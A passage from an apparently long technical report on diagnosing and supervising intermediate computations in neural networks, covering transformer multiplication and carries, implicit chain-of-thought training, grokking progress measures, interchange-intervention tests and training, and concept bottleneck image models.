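| Hundreds | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

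With four-digit factors, the answer has up to eight digits, and computing the middle ones takes the most information. The units digit depends on one product of two digits. The thousands digit depends on the four products in its own column and, through the carry, on the six products in the columns to its right.

### Locating the failure

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer end to end on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. They wrote all the numbers backwards, so the network produced the units digit first, as a person would. It got under 1% of products right but about 81% of individual digits, so a typical answer had one or two of its eight digits wrong. Accuracy was just as poor on the training examples, so the network had not memorised them, and accuracy was no better after 60 passes through the data.

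The loss for each digit showed which digits the network was failing to learn. The units, tens and leading digits reached almost zero loss very early, and the hundreds digit followed later. The loss for the other four digits, from the thousands to the millions, levelled off and stayed high. By then only these four digits still produced sizeable gradients, but gradient descent could not reduce their loss. A 12-layer network failed in the same way, with about 1% of products and 80% of digits correct, so adding layers was not enough.

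The researchers knew which outputs were wrong but not what had gone wrong inside the network. To find out, they compared it with a network that could multiply.

### A network that learned from disappearing steps

The working network was trained with implicit chain of thought. A chain of thought is the series of steps a language model writes before its answer. In the implicit version, the model trains with written steps but eventually has to answer without them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) described an early method, which trained an extra network to imitate the activations of a model that wrote out its steps.

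Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They trained a model to write all the steps, then removed the steps gradually from the beginning while training continued. For 12 × 34, the steps are the two rows of long multiplication, 48 and 360. With the digits reversed, training goes through these stages:

| Stage | What the model writes before the answer 8 0 4 |
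|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 |
| 6 | Nothing |

Deng and colleagues used this method to train GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. When they trained the same model on answers alone, it scored 29% on four-digit numbers and 0% on nine-digit ones.

The training was fragile because each removal changes the task abruptly. In one successful run on seven-digit numbers, accuracy briefly fell to zero and then recovered. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random seed, yet one solved the task and the other failed. Low accuracy partway through this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that the run will fail.

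Removing the steps also removes the record that a developer would read. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a small transformer multiplying 983 by 43 correctly wrote the six partial products, 36000, 2700, 3200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave their sum as 43992 instead of 42269. A developer can see from these steps that the fault is in the last line, where the format required the model to add all the terms at once with no subtotals. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their models lose these readable steps, and suggest using probes to study what replaces them.

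Bai and colleagues took up that suggestion. With implicit chain-of-thought training, a two-layer transformer with the same architecture as the one that had failed got 100% of four-digit products right. The original network therefore failed because end-to-end training had not found the right weights. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, a plain-language account of the research, instead attributes the failure to an architecture that could not store and retrieve intermediate information.

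Two tests showed what the failed network lacked:

- **Sensitivity.** The researchers changed one input digit at random and measured how much the network's scores for each output digit moved. In correct multiplication, an input digit can affect its own column and every column to the left. The working network showed this pattern, while in the failed one the middle output digits did not respond properly to the earlier input digits.
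- **Probes.** The researchers trained linear probes to read the running value $\hat{c}_k$ from the second layer, just after its attention heads, several of which work side by side in each layer. The probes were much more accurate on the working network.

The working network's attention patterns suggested how it obtained the running value. In the first layer, each head attended to a pair of input digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position in the sequence. The second layer then collected the products that each output digit needed.

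The working network collected its products by column, although the written steps it trained on were rows. For 12 × 34, the rows are 48 + 360, and the running value of 10 in the tens column appears in neither. A developer who looked only for the rows might have concluded that the network was not following any multiplication procedure.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) also questions the assumption that the removed steps end up stacked through the network's layers. In its experiments, transformers learned to simulate 25 steps of a simple state machine. The more written steps they learned to do without, the less accurate they became on inputs from a different distribution than the training data.

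### Training the network on the missing value

Bai and colleagues then went back to training a two-layer transformer without written steps, but added a loss for the running value. They attached a small linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer. If $z_i^h$ is the readout from head $h$ when the network is predicting digit $i$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2} \sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8} \sum_{i=0}^{7} \left(z_i^h - \hat{c}_i\right)^2$$

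This is the combined loss from the start of the report, with the running value as the only supervised step. In the tens column of 12 × 34, both readouts should be 10. A readout of 0 would add to the loss even if the network wrote the correct digit, because 0 leaves out the carry.

The network now got 99% of products right. It again learned the units, tens and leading digits first, but then continued inwards to the hundreds, thousands, ten-thousands and millions digits, and finally the hundred-thousands digit. This differs from the textbook order, in which the leading digit comes last.

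The repaired network also worked somewhat differently from the one that had learned from disappearing steps, although the two had the same architecture and nearly the same score. Both collected pairs of digits in a similar way, but one of the repaired network's heads attended to all the digits needed for an output at the same time.

By Zeller's standard, this is good evidence for the diagnosis. The researchers changed only the readouts in the architecture, and the network still had to compute the running value itself. But the repair required retraining, as it did for the insertion-sort network.

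The experiment leaves some doubt about what the extra loss contributed. To predict the running value, the two heads had to gather the right digits, and that alone might have been enough to get the network past the point where it was stuck. Training the heads to predict the column sum without the carry would help to test this. The readouts also do not feed into the answer, and the network may not use a value that a probe can decode. Supervising the running value raised accuracy from under 1% to 99%, so it would be surprising if the value were irrelevant, but the accuracy alone does not show how the network uses it.

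Bai and colleagues say the fix is specific to this task. Someone had to know that a single number summarises everything needed for a column, and be able to compute that number for every training example. They hope more general methods will help with other tasks where an output depends on many distant inputs.

### Other ways out of the same failure

The running value was missing from the failed network, but a network can learn to multiply without direct supervision of that value. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications, with no intermediate supervision. It got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right in three runs with a space between digits, and 1% in the only run without spaces.

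A transformer predicts each symbol from the activations at the position before it. Without spaces, the same activations have to represent one digit and prepare the next. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that each space gives the network a position used only to prepare the next digit. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a related idea in its analysis of parity. When training removes a written step, blank padding replaces it, so the network can still use that position for its calculations.

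Satariyan and colleagues also tested whether the network used the carry. They replaced the activations at the space before the thousands digit with those from another multiplication that had a different carry but, in nearly all cases, the same column sum. When they did this just before the last layer, the output changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases. Because the column sums matched, the test doesn't show whether the space held the carry or the running value.

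For the ten-thousands digit, the carry first took effect at the space for the digit on its left and only later at its own. A developer who checked only the expected position would have thought the carry was missing. The network's remaining errors were mostly in the two middle digits and almost always off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would produce such errors, but so could a small error in the digit itself, because the network represents digits as points on a circle, where a small shift gives a neighbouring digit.

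Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report another solution in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*. Their one-layer transformer got 0% of five-digit products right. Adding layers raised this to 79.1%, and adding layers and reversing the answer's digits raised it to 99.9%, still without written steps. Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network also wrote its digits in reverse but failed, so the outcome must depend on other details of training too. The diagnosis of what the failed network lacked seems right, but intermediate supervision was only one way to supply it.

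Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, where an output digit depends on inputs far away in the sequence. Wei (2026) disputes this broader part of the diagnosis in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the dependencies come from writing the problem as a single line. When ordinary code arranges the products of binary digits in a grid, each step of multiplication only has to move values to neighbouring cells and resolve carries locally.

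Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to predict the next state of this grid from a correct earlier state, and rounded every cell to a whole number after each step. After training on 2- to 6-bit numbers, the network was correct on every test, including those with 4,096-bit numbers. This supports Wei's claim about multiplication but does not contradict Bai and colleagues' finding about their transformer, which received the digits in a line and had to form the products itself.

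The comparison networks are more worrying for anyone who relies on step-by-step checks. Wei reports that five other architectures also predicted single steps with 100% accuracy, but all fell to 0% when they ran repeatedly on numbers longer than those in training. The single-step figure is puzzling for one of the five, which processes each cell without seeing its neighbours and so can't know what should move into it. With the other four, a developer who supplied correct states and checked one step at a time on short numbers would have found nothing wrong.

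### Progress before the score changes

Bai and colleagues knew which value to look for because it came from arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by contrast, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had to work out what a network was doing before they could measure its progress.

Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on the remaining pairs. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

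When Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network, they found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating around a circle. It scored each possible answer $c$ with a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

Each term is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The network used five values of $k$, known as its key frequencies. Removing any of them from its output made the loss much worse, while removing all the other frequencies improved it.

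The researchers then went back through the training run and calculated two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the rotation method becomes able to solve the task. Excluded loss is the network's loss on its training examples when the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the rotation method instead of memorised answers.

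| Epochs | Ordinary losses | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Stays high | Falls | Memorising the examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Starts to fall | Rises | Building the rotation method |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Discarding the memorised answers |

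A developer watching the ordinary losses would have seen no change for 8,000 epochs, even though the network was learning the method it would eventually use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account. The network first memorises the training data. In the two stages that follow, it refines its frequencies, and weight decay, a constant pressure towards small weights, removes what remains of the memorised solution.

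The textbook procedure, which adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is too large, would have been the wrong standard. A developer who looked for those steps would have reported a mismatch at every checkpoint, including the final one. But Nanda and colleagues' measures depend on the key frequencies, which they identified from the finished network, so nobody could have calculated the measures during the first run. Nanda and colleagues also note that the analysis took a lot of manual work, applies to small networks on one task, and cannot predict when the sudden improvement will come.

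A measure that worked on one training run may be misleading on another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that similarly structured networks often learn different algorithms for the same task, and that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can change which of two algorithms it learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. If so, a measure based on the abstract algorithm might work for both, but a developer would need to find that algorithm first.

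### The order in which networks learn arithmetic

Networks may learn the steps of a textbook algorithm in a very different order from the one it prescribes, so reading a checkpoint from the first step and stopping at the first mistake may not suit how they learn. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The textbook method starts with the units, but the networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. Writing the answer backwards, so that the units came first, did not change this order and made training slower.

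Zhao and colleagues explain this by how much a single input digit helps predict the answer. Changing 349 to 949 is likely to increase the total's thousands digit. But the 9 in 349 doesn't help predict the total's units digit, because the other three units digits are random. They propose that networks learn the easiest relationships first, and that an input digit becomes informative about its own column once the network has some information about the carry out of that column.

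To test this, they trained a network on reversed answers whose thousands digit was a random number from 0 to 3. The network failed to learn any of the other digits, even though their training answers were correct. The same happened when the thousands digit was correct but training ignored errors in it. Randomising the units digit did not stop the network from learning the other digits.

The first wrong step in the algorithm may therefore not be what is holding training back. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the units digit could not improve until the network had learned the thousands digit, even though textbook addition starts with the units, which need nothing from the other columns, and ends with the thousands. A developer who compared the half-trained network with the textbook procedure would find the first error in the units column and might add more training on units.

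Performance on one part of a task can also get worse temporarily even when nothing is broken. When Zhao and colleagues trained a network to compare two numbers, it first learned to compare their thousands digits. It then got worse at this as it learned to recognise equal numbers, but later recovered.

Larger networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and a pretrained model with a billion parameters still learned addition from the highest digit down. Training on written steps changed the order but did not produce the textbook one. Zhao and colleagues suggest supervising column sums and carries as a remedy, but they have not tested it. Bai and colleagues' result makes this worth trying, although their repaired network did not learn its digits in textbook order either.

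Qiu and colleagues considered the difficulty of each calculation as well as the digit's position. They trained a one-layer transformer to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit and grouped the examples by the steps they required. Some needed only the product of two digits, some also needed a carry from the previous column, and some needed a carry that affected the next column. The loss fell in that order, with a delay between groups that they call a "time lag". They compare this with how people learn easy tasks before hard ones.

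They also found that different attention heads handled different parts of the task. In a network with three heads, disabling one raised the average loss on simple products from zero to 5.55, while disabling either of the others raised it to at most 0.63. An earlier study, *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), similarly concluded that transformers split multiplication into subtasks and compute them in parallel, whereas the textbook procedure does them in sequence.

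For addition, Qiu and colleagues' network learned the units digit of the sum fastest, while Zhao and colleagues found that the highest digit came first, even in sums of only two numbers. The networks differed in depth and training set-up, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. For multiplication by a single digit, both groups found that their networks learned the highest and lowest digits early. The disagreement on addition means a developer can't infer the order of learning from the algorithm alone.

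The time lag Qiu and colleagues reported also means a mistake at one checkpoint may not need fixing. A network that handles simple products but drops carries may only need more training, whereas Bai and colleagues' network still got the middle digits wrong after 60 passes through its data. Separate loss curves for each digit or subtask help distinguish these cases, but not conclusively, because the ordinary losses in Nanda and colleagues' experiment also stayed flat for thousands of epochs before the network improved. Probing several checkpoints for the running value could show whether it was gradually becoming easier to read while the loss stayed flat. Bai and colleagues did not report probing for it over the course of training.

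## Testing by swapping internal values

Bai and colleagues' probes could read the running value in multiplication, but this didn't show whether the network used it. Darade and Thorat investigated the same question on another task in *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026). Their probes could read every intermediate value they were looking for, but when they tested how the network used those values, they found that it worked differently than they had expected.

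### Readable but unused

The network's task was to find one digit of a number written in another base. It received a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 at the right. In base 16, for example, 255 has two digits, and both stand for 15, because 15 × 16 + 15 = 255. The answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The formula suggests a target procedure that computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, drops the fractional part, and takes the remainder after dividing by $B$. For 255 in base 16 at position 1, these steps give 16, 15.94, 15 and 15.

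Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers end to end on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% correct on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data. They then trained linear probes to read each value from the activations at every layer and position, and scored the probes by $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect reading and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For comparison, they tried to predict the same values directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$.

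| Value | Where probes read it best | $R^2$ from activations | $R^2$ from the inputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Position of $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$, with or without the fraction | Position of $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The values even peaked in the order the formula suggests, so a developer could reasonably have concluded that the network was following it. The one reason for doubt was that probes could also read the intermediate values from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases almost as well as after training.

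If the output positions were reading the quotient $N/B^D$ from the position of $D$, replacing that quotient should change the answer. Darade and Thorat ran a network on one problem but, at every layer, replaced what the output positions read from the position of $D$ with what they would have read there on a second problem. Suppose the first problem is 255 in base 16 at position 1, and the second replaces 255 with 100. The second quotient is 6.25, so a network that used the quotient would answer 6 instead of 15.

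| The second problem differs only in | Network keeps its original answer | Network gives the second problem's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions were therefore taking only the digit position from this place, even though the quotient was readable there too.

The timing also didn't fit the quotient, because the output positions got most of the useful information from the position of $D$ before the quotient was most readable. When Darade and Thorat stopped the output positions from reading that position in layers 2 to 9, accuracy was still 91.04%. Blocking layer 1 as well cut it to 35.06%. They also searched for a small set of connections that would be enough to get most answers right. With about a fifth of the candidate connections, the networks still got 93.40% of answers right, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output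 positions along mostly separate routes.

The networks may still carry out something like the formula at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat did not analyze. Nobody had trained these networks on the intermediate values, but such training could still have left the quotient unused, like the carry in 47 + 38.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Darade and Thorat's replacement test is a form of interchange intervention. In a basic interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, copies the activations at one location from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. The researcher makes the same swap in the target procedure and compares its answer with the network's.

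Suppose a procedure adds three numbers as $(a + b) + c$, and a developer thinks that a certain group of a network's activations holds $a + b$. The base input is 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 9, and the source input is 6, 1 and 7, which add up to 14. The value of $a + b$ is 5 for the base and 7 for the source. Replacing the 5 with the source's value of $a + b$ changes the base calculation to 7 + 4 = 11, which is not the sum of either input. The developer then copies the group of activations from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 11, that is evidence that those activations hold $a + b$.

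| What the copied activations contribute | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| $a$ alone | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| The whole sum | 14 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 9 |

Forcing the carry to 0, as in the test for 47 + 38, requires knowing which activations the network uses to represent 0. A swap doesn't require this, because it copies activations from the source run, where the network has already encoded the value. These activations come from an actual input, but combining them with the rest of the base run can still put the network in an unusual state.

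One swap proves little, so researchers make many and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the procedure agree:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(b,s) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{P}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of base and source pairs. $\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer on base $b$ when the activations at location $L$ come from source $s$, and $\mathcal{P}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the procedure's answer when its variable $V$ comes from the same source. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If they match for every possible pair, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it correctly predicts the network's answers both under these swaps and in normal use. Three numbers from 1 to 10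 give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a sample.

The score should be compared with a baseline of about 50%, which a network would get even if it computed the carry but never used it. In about half of all random pairs of two-digit sums, the units columns either both carry or both don't, so the swap should change nothing.

### Turning the test into a training loss

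A developer who can measure this accuracy can also train for it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training, whose loss is

$$L_{\text{swap}}(\theta) = \sum_{b,s} \ell\left(\mathcal{N}^{\theta}_{L \leftarrow s}(b), \; \mathcal{P}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\right)$$

This loss measures whether the final answer changes as it should when an intermediate value changes, whereas the earlier combined loss compares the value itself with the correct one. A network whose carry didn't affect its final answer would therefore have a high loss, however accurately it computed the carry. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce the value in both runs, as well as the later weights that use it. Developers normally add the ordinary loss on the final answer.

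A tiny example shows what the extra loss can correct. A network has to output "true" only when two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. Its two hidden units are supposed to hold one input each, but each also picks up a trace of the other:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. When both inputs are 1, the total is 1.05, and the network is right on all four possible inputs. But if we copy $h_1$ from a source in which both inputs are 1 into a base with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the procedure has two 1s and answers "true", while the network gets 0.5 + 0.5, which is not greater than 1, and answers "false". The network fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps, for an accuracy of 81.25%. After one training update on a failed swap, it passed all 32 and was still right on every ordinary input.

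Geiger and colleagues tried the method on three larger tasks. In the first, each input was a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer: 0 to 3 meant top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. The target procedure reads all four digits and then looks up the answer. The training data left out certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, to test whether the network could handle them.

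The researchers assigned each digit to one quarter of an early layer in an image network. For comparison, they trained another network so that a linear readout could recover each digit from its quarter. This kind of intermediate supervision only makes the value readable. They also tried ordinary training on extra images, made by moving quarters from one grid to another.

| Training | Test answers correct | Swap accuracy, training data | Swap accuracy, test data |
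|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Answers and readable digits | 0% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Answers on extra images | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Swap training | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| Swap training and readable digits | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

The jump from 0% to 93.93% overstates what testing for use adds to supervision, because swap training here gave the network practice with the missing combinations. It included swaps between different places, such as copying a digit from the bottom left of one grid to the top right of another. Without those swaps, test accuracy was only 0.09%. On the training data, which gives a fairer comparison, making the digits readable raised swap accuracy by about half a percentage point, while swap training raised it by about ten, even without swaps between places.

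In the second task, a network read a command and a picture of a grid, then wrote the actions that would take an agent to an object of the right size, colour and shape. The supervised values were those three properties and the distances to the object. The tests used combinations or action sequences absent from training.

| What was new in the test | Answers only | Readable values | Swap training | Both |
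|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour combinations | 55.98% | 76.91% | 74.12% | 80.37% |
| Size combinations | 41.67% | 39.46% | 65.65% | 74.84% |
| Directions | 0% | 0% | 0.26% | 14.72% |
| Longer action sequences | 5.72% | 9.05% | 10.20% | 25.82% |

Training for readable values helped about as much as swap training on colours but did not help on sizes. Combining the two kinds of supervision worked best throughout, so they seem to complement each other, but it still failed on most new directions and longer sequences.

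The third task required BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers supervised the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases. Swap training brought both test accuracy and swap accuracy close to 100%, provided the researchers placed the supervised value in layer 6 or later. Ordinary training on extra sentences also produced perfect test answers, but very low swap accuracy.

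### Networks with a known circuit

Swap training tests only the locations that developers have assigned to a variable. Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$, and one assigned unit computes this. Of two spare units, one could add $x$ to the output and the other subtract it. Every swap of the assigned unit would then give the right answer, even though changing either spare unit would change the output.

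Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, added a loss for the spare parts:

$$L_{\text{strict}}(\theta) = \sum_{b,s} \ell\left(\mathcal{N}^{\theta}_{U \leftarrow s}(b), \; y_b\right)$$

where $U$ is a part with no assigned variable and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base. Copying such a part from another run should make no difference, and the loss penalises the network if it does. When Gupta and colleagues left this term out, parts that were supposed to be irrelevant often affected the answer. With it, their effect was low.

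They used the stricter training to build 86 small transformers with known circuits. A circuit is the set of parts that carries out a particular job. For 85 of the networks, they started with short programs and a compiler called Tracr, which turns programs into transformers much as ALTA does. The remaining network completes sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to" with the right name, using a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. Compiled transformers are a poor substitute for trained ones because most of their weights are zero. The new networks follow the same circuits, but their weights are much more like those of ordinarily trained networks.

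The purpose was to test tools that search a network for its circuit. Like Faro and colleagues' planted bugs, a planted circuit gives a correct answer to check the tool against. Gupta and colleagues compared five tools on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown which was better. A third method, based on gradients, did about as well as ACDC.

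Some of that ranking may be specific to these networks. Their gradients were very small, which could put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage, possibly because the researchers had trained the networks until they passed every swap in the validation data. The circuits may also not be entirely correct. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts outside the circuit affected the output. Zeroing is a less reliable test because it can create states that never otherwise occur in the network, but the result suggests that a network can pass the kind of intervention it was trained on and still fail another. Each network also runs only one small algorithm, so a tool that works on these networks may fail on a large language model.

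### Finding where a value is

Swap training lets developers choose where a network should store each variable, but some locations may not work. In the task with four handwritten digits, Geiger and colleagues had to place each value directly above its part of the image, and locations nearer the output did not work. In a network someone else trained, developers have to search for the value, and it may not be stored in any particular group of neurons.

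Suppose two neurons store $a + b$ as their sum and $c$ as their difference. They hold 4.5 and 0.5 for the base above (2, 3 and 4), and 7 and 0 for the source (6, 1 and 7). Copying either neuron alone from the source would change both $a + b$ and $c$. The correct swap changes the sum from 5 to 7 and keeps the difference at 4, so the neurons should hold 5.5 and 1.5.

Distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the activations, which amounts to describing them along new directions, and swaps only some of those directions. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are the chosen directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the new activations are

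$$h' = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations in the base and source runs. The method adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until as many swaps as possible match the procedure, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

Even the best directions often match only some of the time. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then searched each of its 12 layers for the inputs and every possible partial sum (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*). The three numbers were separate up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers, $a + b$, matched better than the other partial sums, probably because the model reads from left to right, but no partial sum matched perfectly.

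A swap accuracy of 70% could mean that the network follows the procedure on most inputs, or that the procedure is a misleading description of how it handles all of them. Pîslar and colleagues address this by letting different procedures explain different inputs. Their method records which swaps succeed under each procedure, then assigns each procedure the largest group of inputs it can explain at a chosen accuracy. Any remaining inputs go to a trivial procedure that computes the whole answer in one step, which always fits but explains nothing.

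They also applied the method to a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When they required every swap to match, none of the single procedures they compared explained more than about half the inputs, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to match, every procedure they tried could explain all the inputs. A score of 80% on this task would therefore not help a developer choose between them.

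For debugging, a combined description could at least show which inputs the usual step-by-step check applies to. But it is easier to fit than a single procedure, because the method groups the inputs using the same swap results it is meant to explain. A developer would want to check that the grouping predicts the results of new swaps before relying on it.

### Matching any network to any procedure

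Rotation is a modest amount of freedom to give the search. If a network stores a value in a more complicated way, a rotation will miss it, so it is tempting to allow more flexible mappings between the network's activations and the procedure's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the mapping, except that it must be reversible, the swap test becomes meaningless. Some mapping will make every swap match any procedure for the task, under these conditions:

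- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is endless, as with written text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable in the procedure a place, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

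The first two conditions allow the mapping to recover the whole input from the activations. In the $(a + b) + c$ example, it can identify the base input as 2, 3 and 4. When the swap supplies 7 for $a + b$, the mapping can look up the correct result, 11, and return activations that make the network output 11. The swap succeeds even if the network never computes $a + b$, because the mapping has done the addition.

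Sutter and colleagues observed this problem in experiments. They used a small neural network as the mapping and tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on working out who received an object. Swap accuracy was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. The researchers could also match the two smallest models to the procedure, although those models never learned the task. When the mapping was a rotation instead, the largest model's swap accuracy rose during training roughly as its performance on the task improved.

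The flexible mappings failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the mappings' training data. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose a mapping that has memorised its examples, but some bad mappings could still pass.

The main reply is that developers must restrict the mappings before running the test. Sutter and colleagues suggest searching only linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant values linearly, but they know of no general rule for choosing. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the unrestricted version as a minimal definition of carrying out a procedure, because it lets someone control the network's answers as the procedure predicts. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training,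 and that this requires mappings close to how the network works.

Intermediate supervision has an advantage here because developers choose the place and meaning of each value before training, which leaves little freedom in the mapping. They lose this advantage if the test fails at the chosen place and they then use a flexible search to find the value elsewhere.

A linear mapping isn't always safe either. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Rotations had failed to find one, but the swaps began to work when the researchers allowed a slightly more flexible linear mapping, which also stretches and mixes two of the rotated directions. For example, 27 + 64 has a carry of 1 and gives 91, while 18 + 11 has a carry of 0, so copying the second sum's carry into the first should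 give 81.

The researchers found that the two directions the mapping had joined were unrelated. Along one, sums with a carry were separate from sums without one. Moving the activations far enough along the other raised or lowered the answer by ten, but ordinary sums never went that far. The mapping used the first direction to detect the carry and the second to change the answer, a link the model did not appear to use itself. *Parasite Features* proves that a linear mapping can always do this when both directions exist and the activations are separated well enough along them. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can too.

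Removing the suspected value is a useful second test, since a network that relies on its carry should add badly without it. When the researchers removed both directions from Llama's activations, its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need the two directions to add, although it may normally use them, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

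## Image models trained on named concepts

In the cases so far, a known algorithm could supply the correct value for every step. For many tasks, people can name the intermediate quantities but cannot write a procedure that computes them. A radiologist can point out a bone spur in an X-ray, for example, but nobody has an exact rule for finding one in the pixels. Developers can still supervise such quantities if people label them, but the labels depend on human judgement and cover only what somebody thought to name.

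### Predicting the concepts first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split an image network into two parts. The first, $g$, scores the image $x$ for each concept on a fixed list. The second, $f$, computes the answer from those scores alone, so the network's prediction is $f(g(x))$.

The experiments covered two tasks. One was to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

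Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training trains $f$ on the correct concept values, which is a form of teacher forcing. Sequential training fits $g$ first, then trains $f$ on $g$'s scores. Joint training fits both at once with the combined loss, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss.

| Training | Knee grade: typical error | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
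|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Answers only | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3%, read with a probe |

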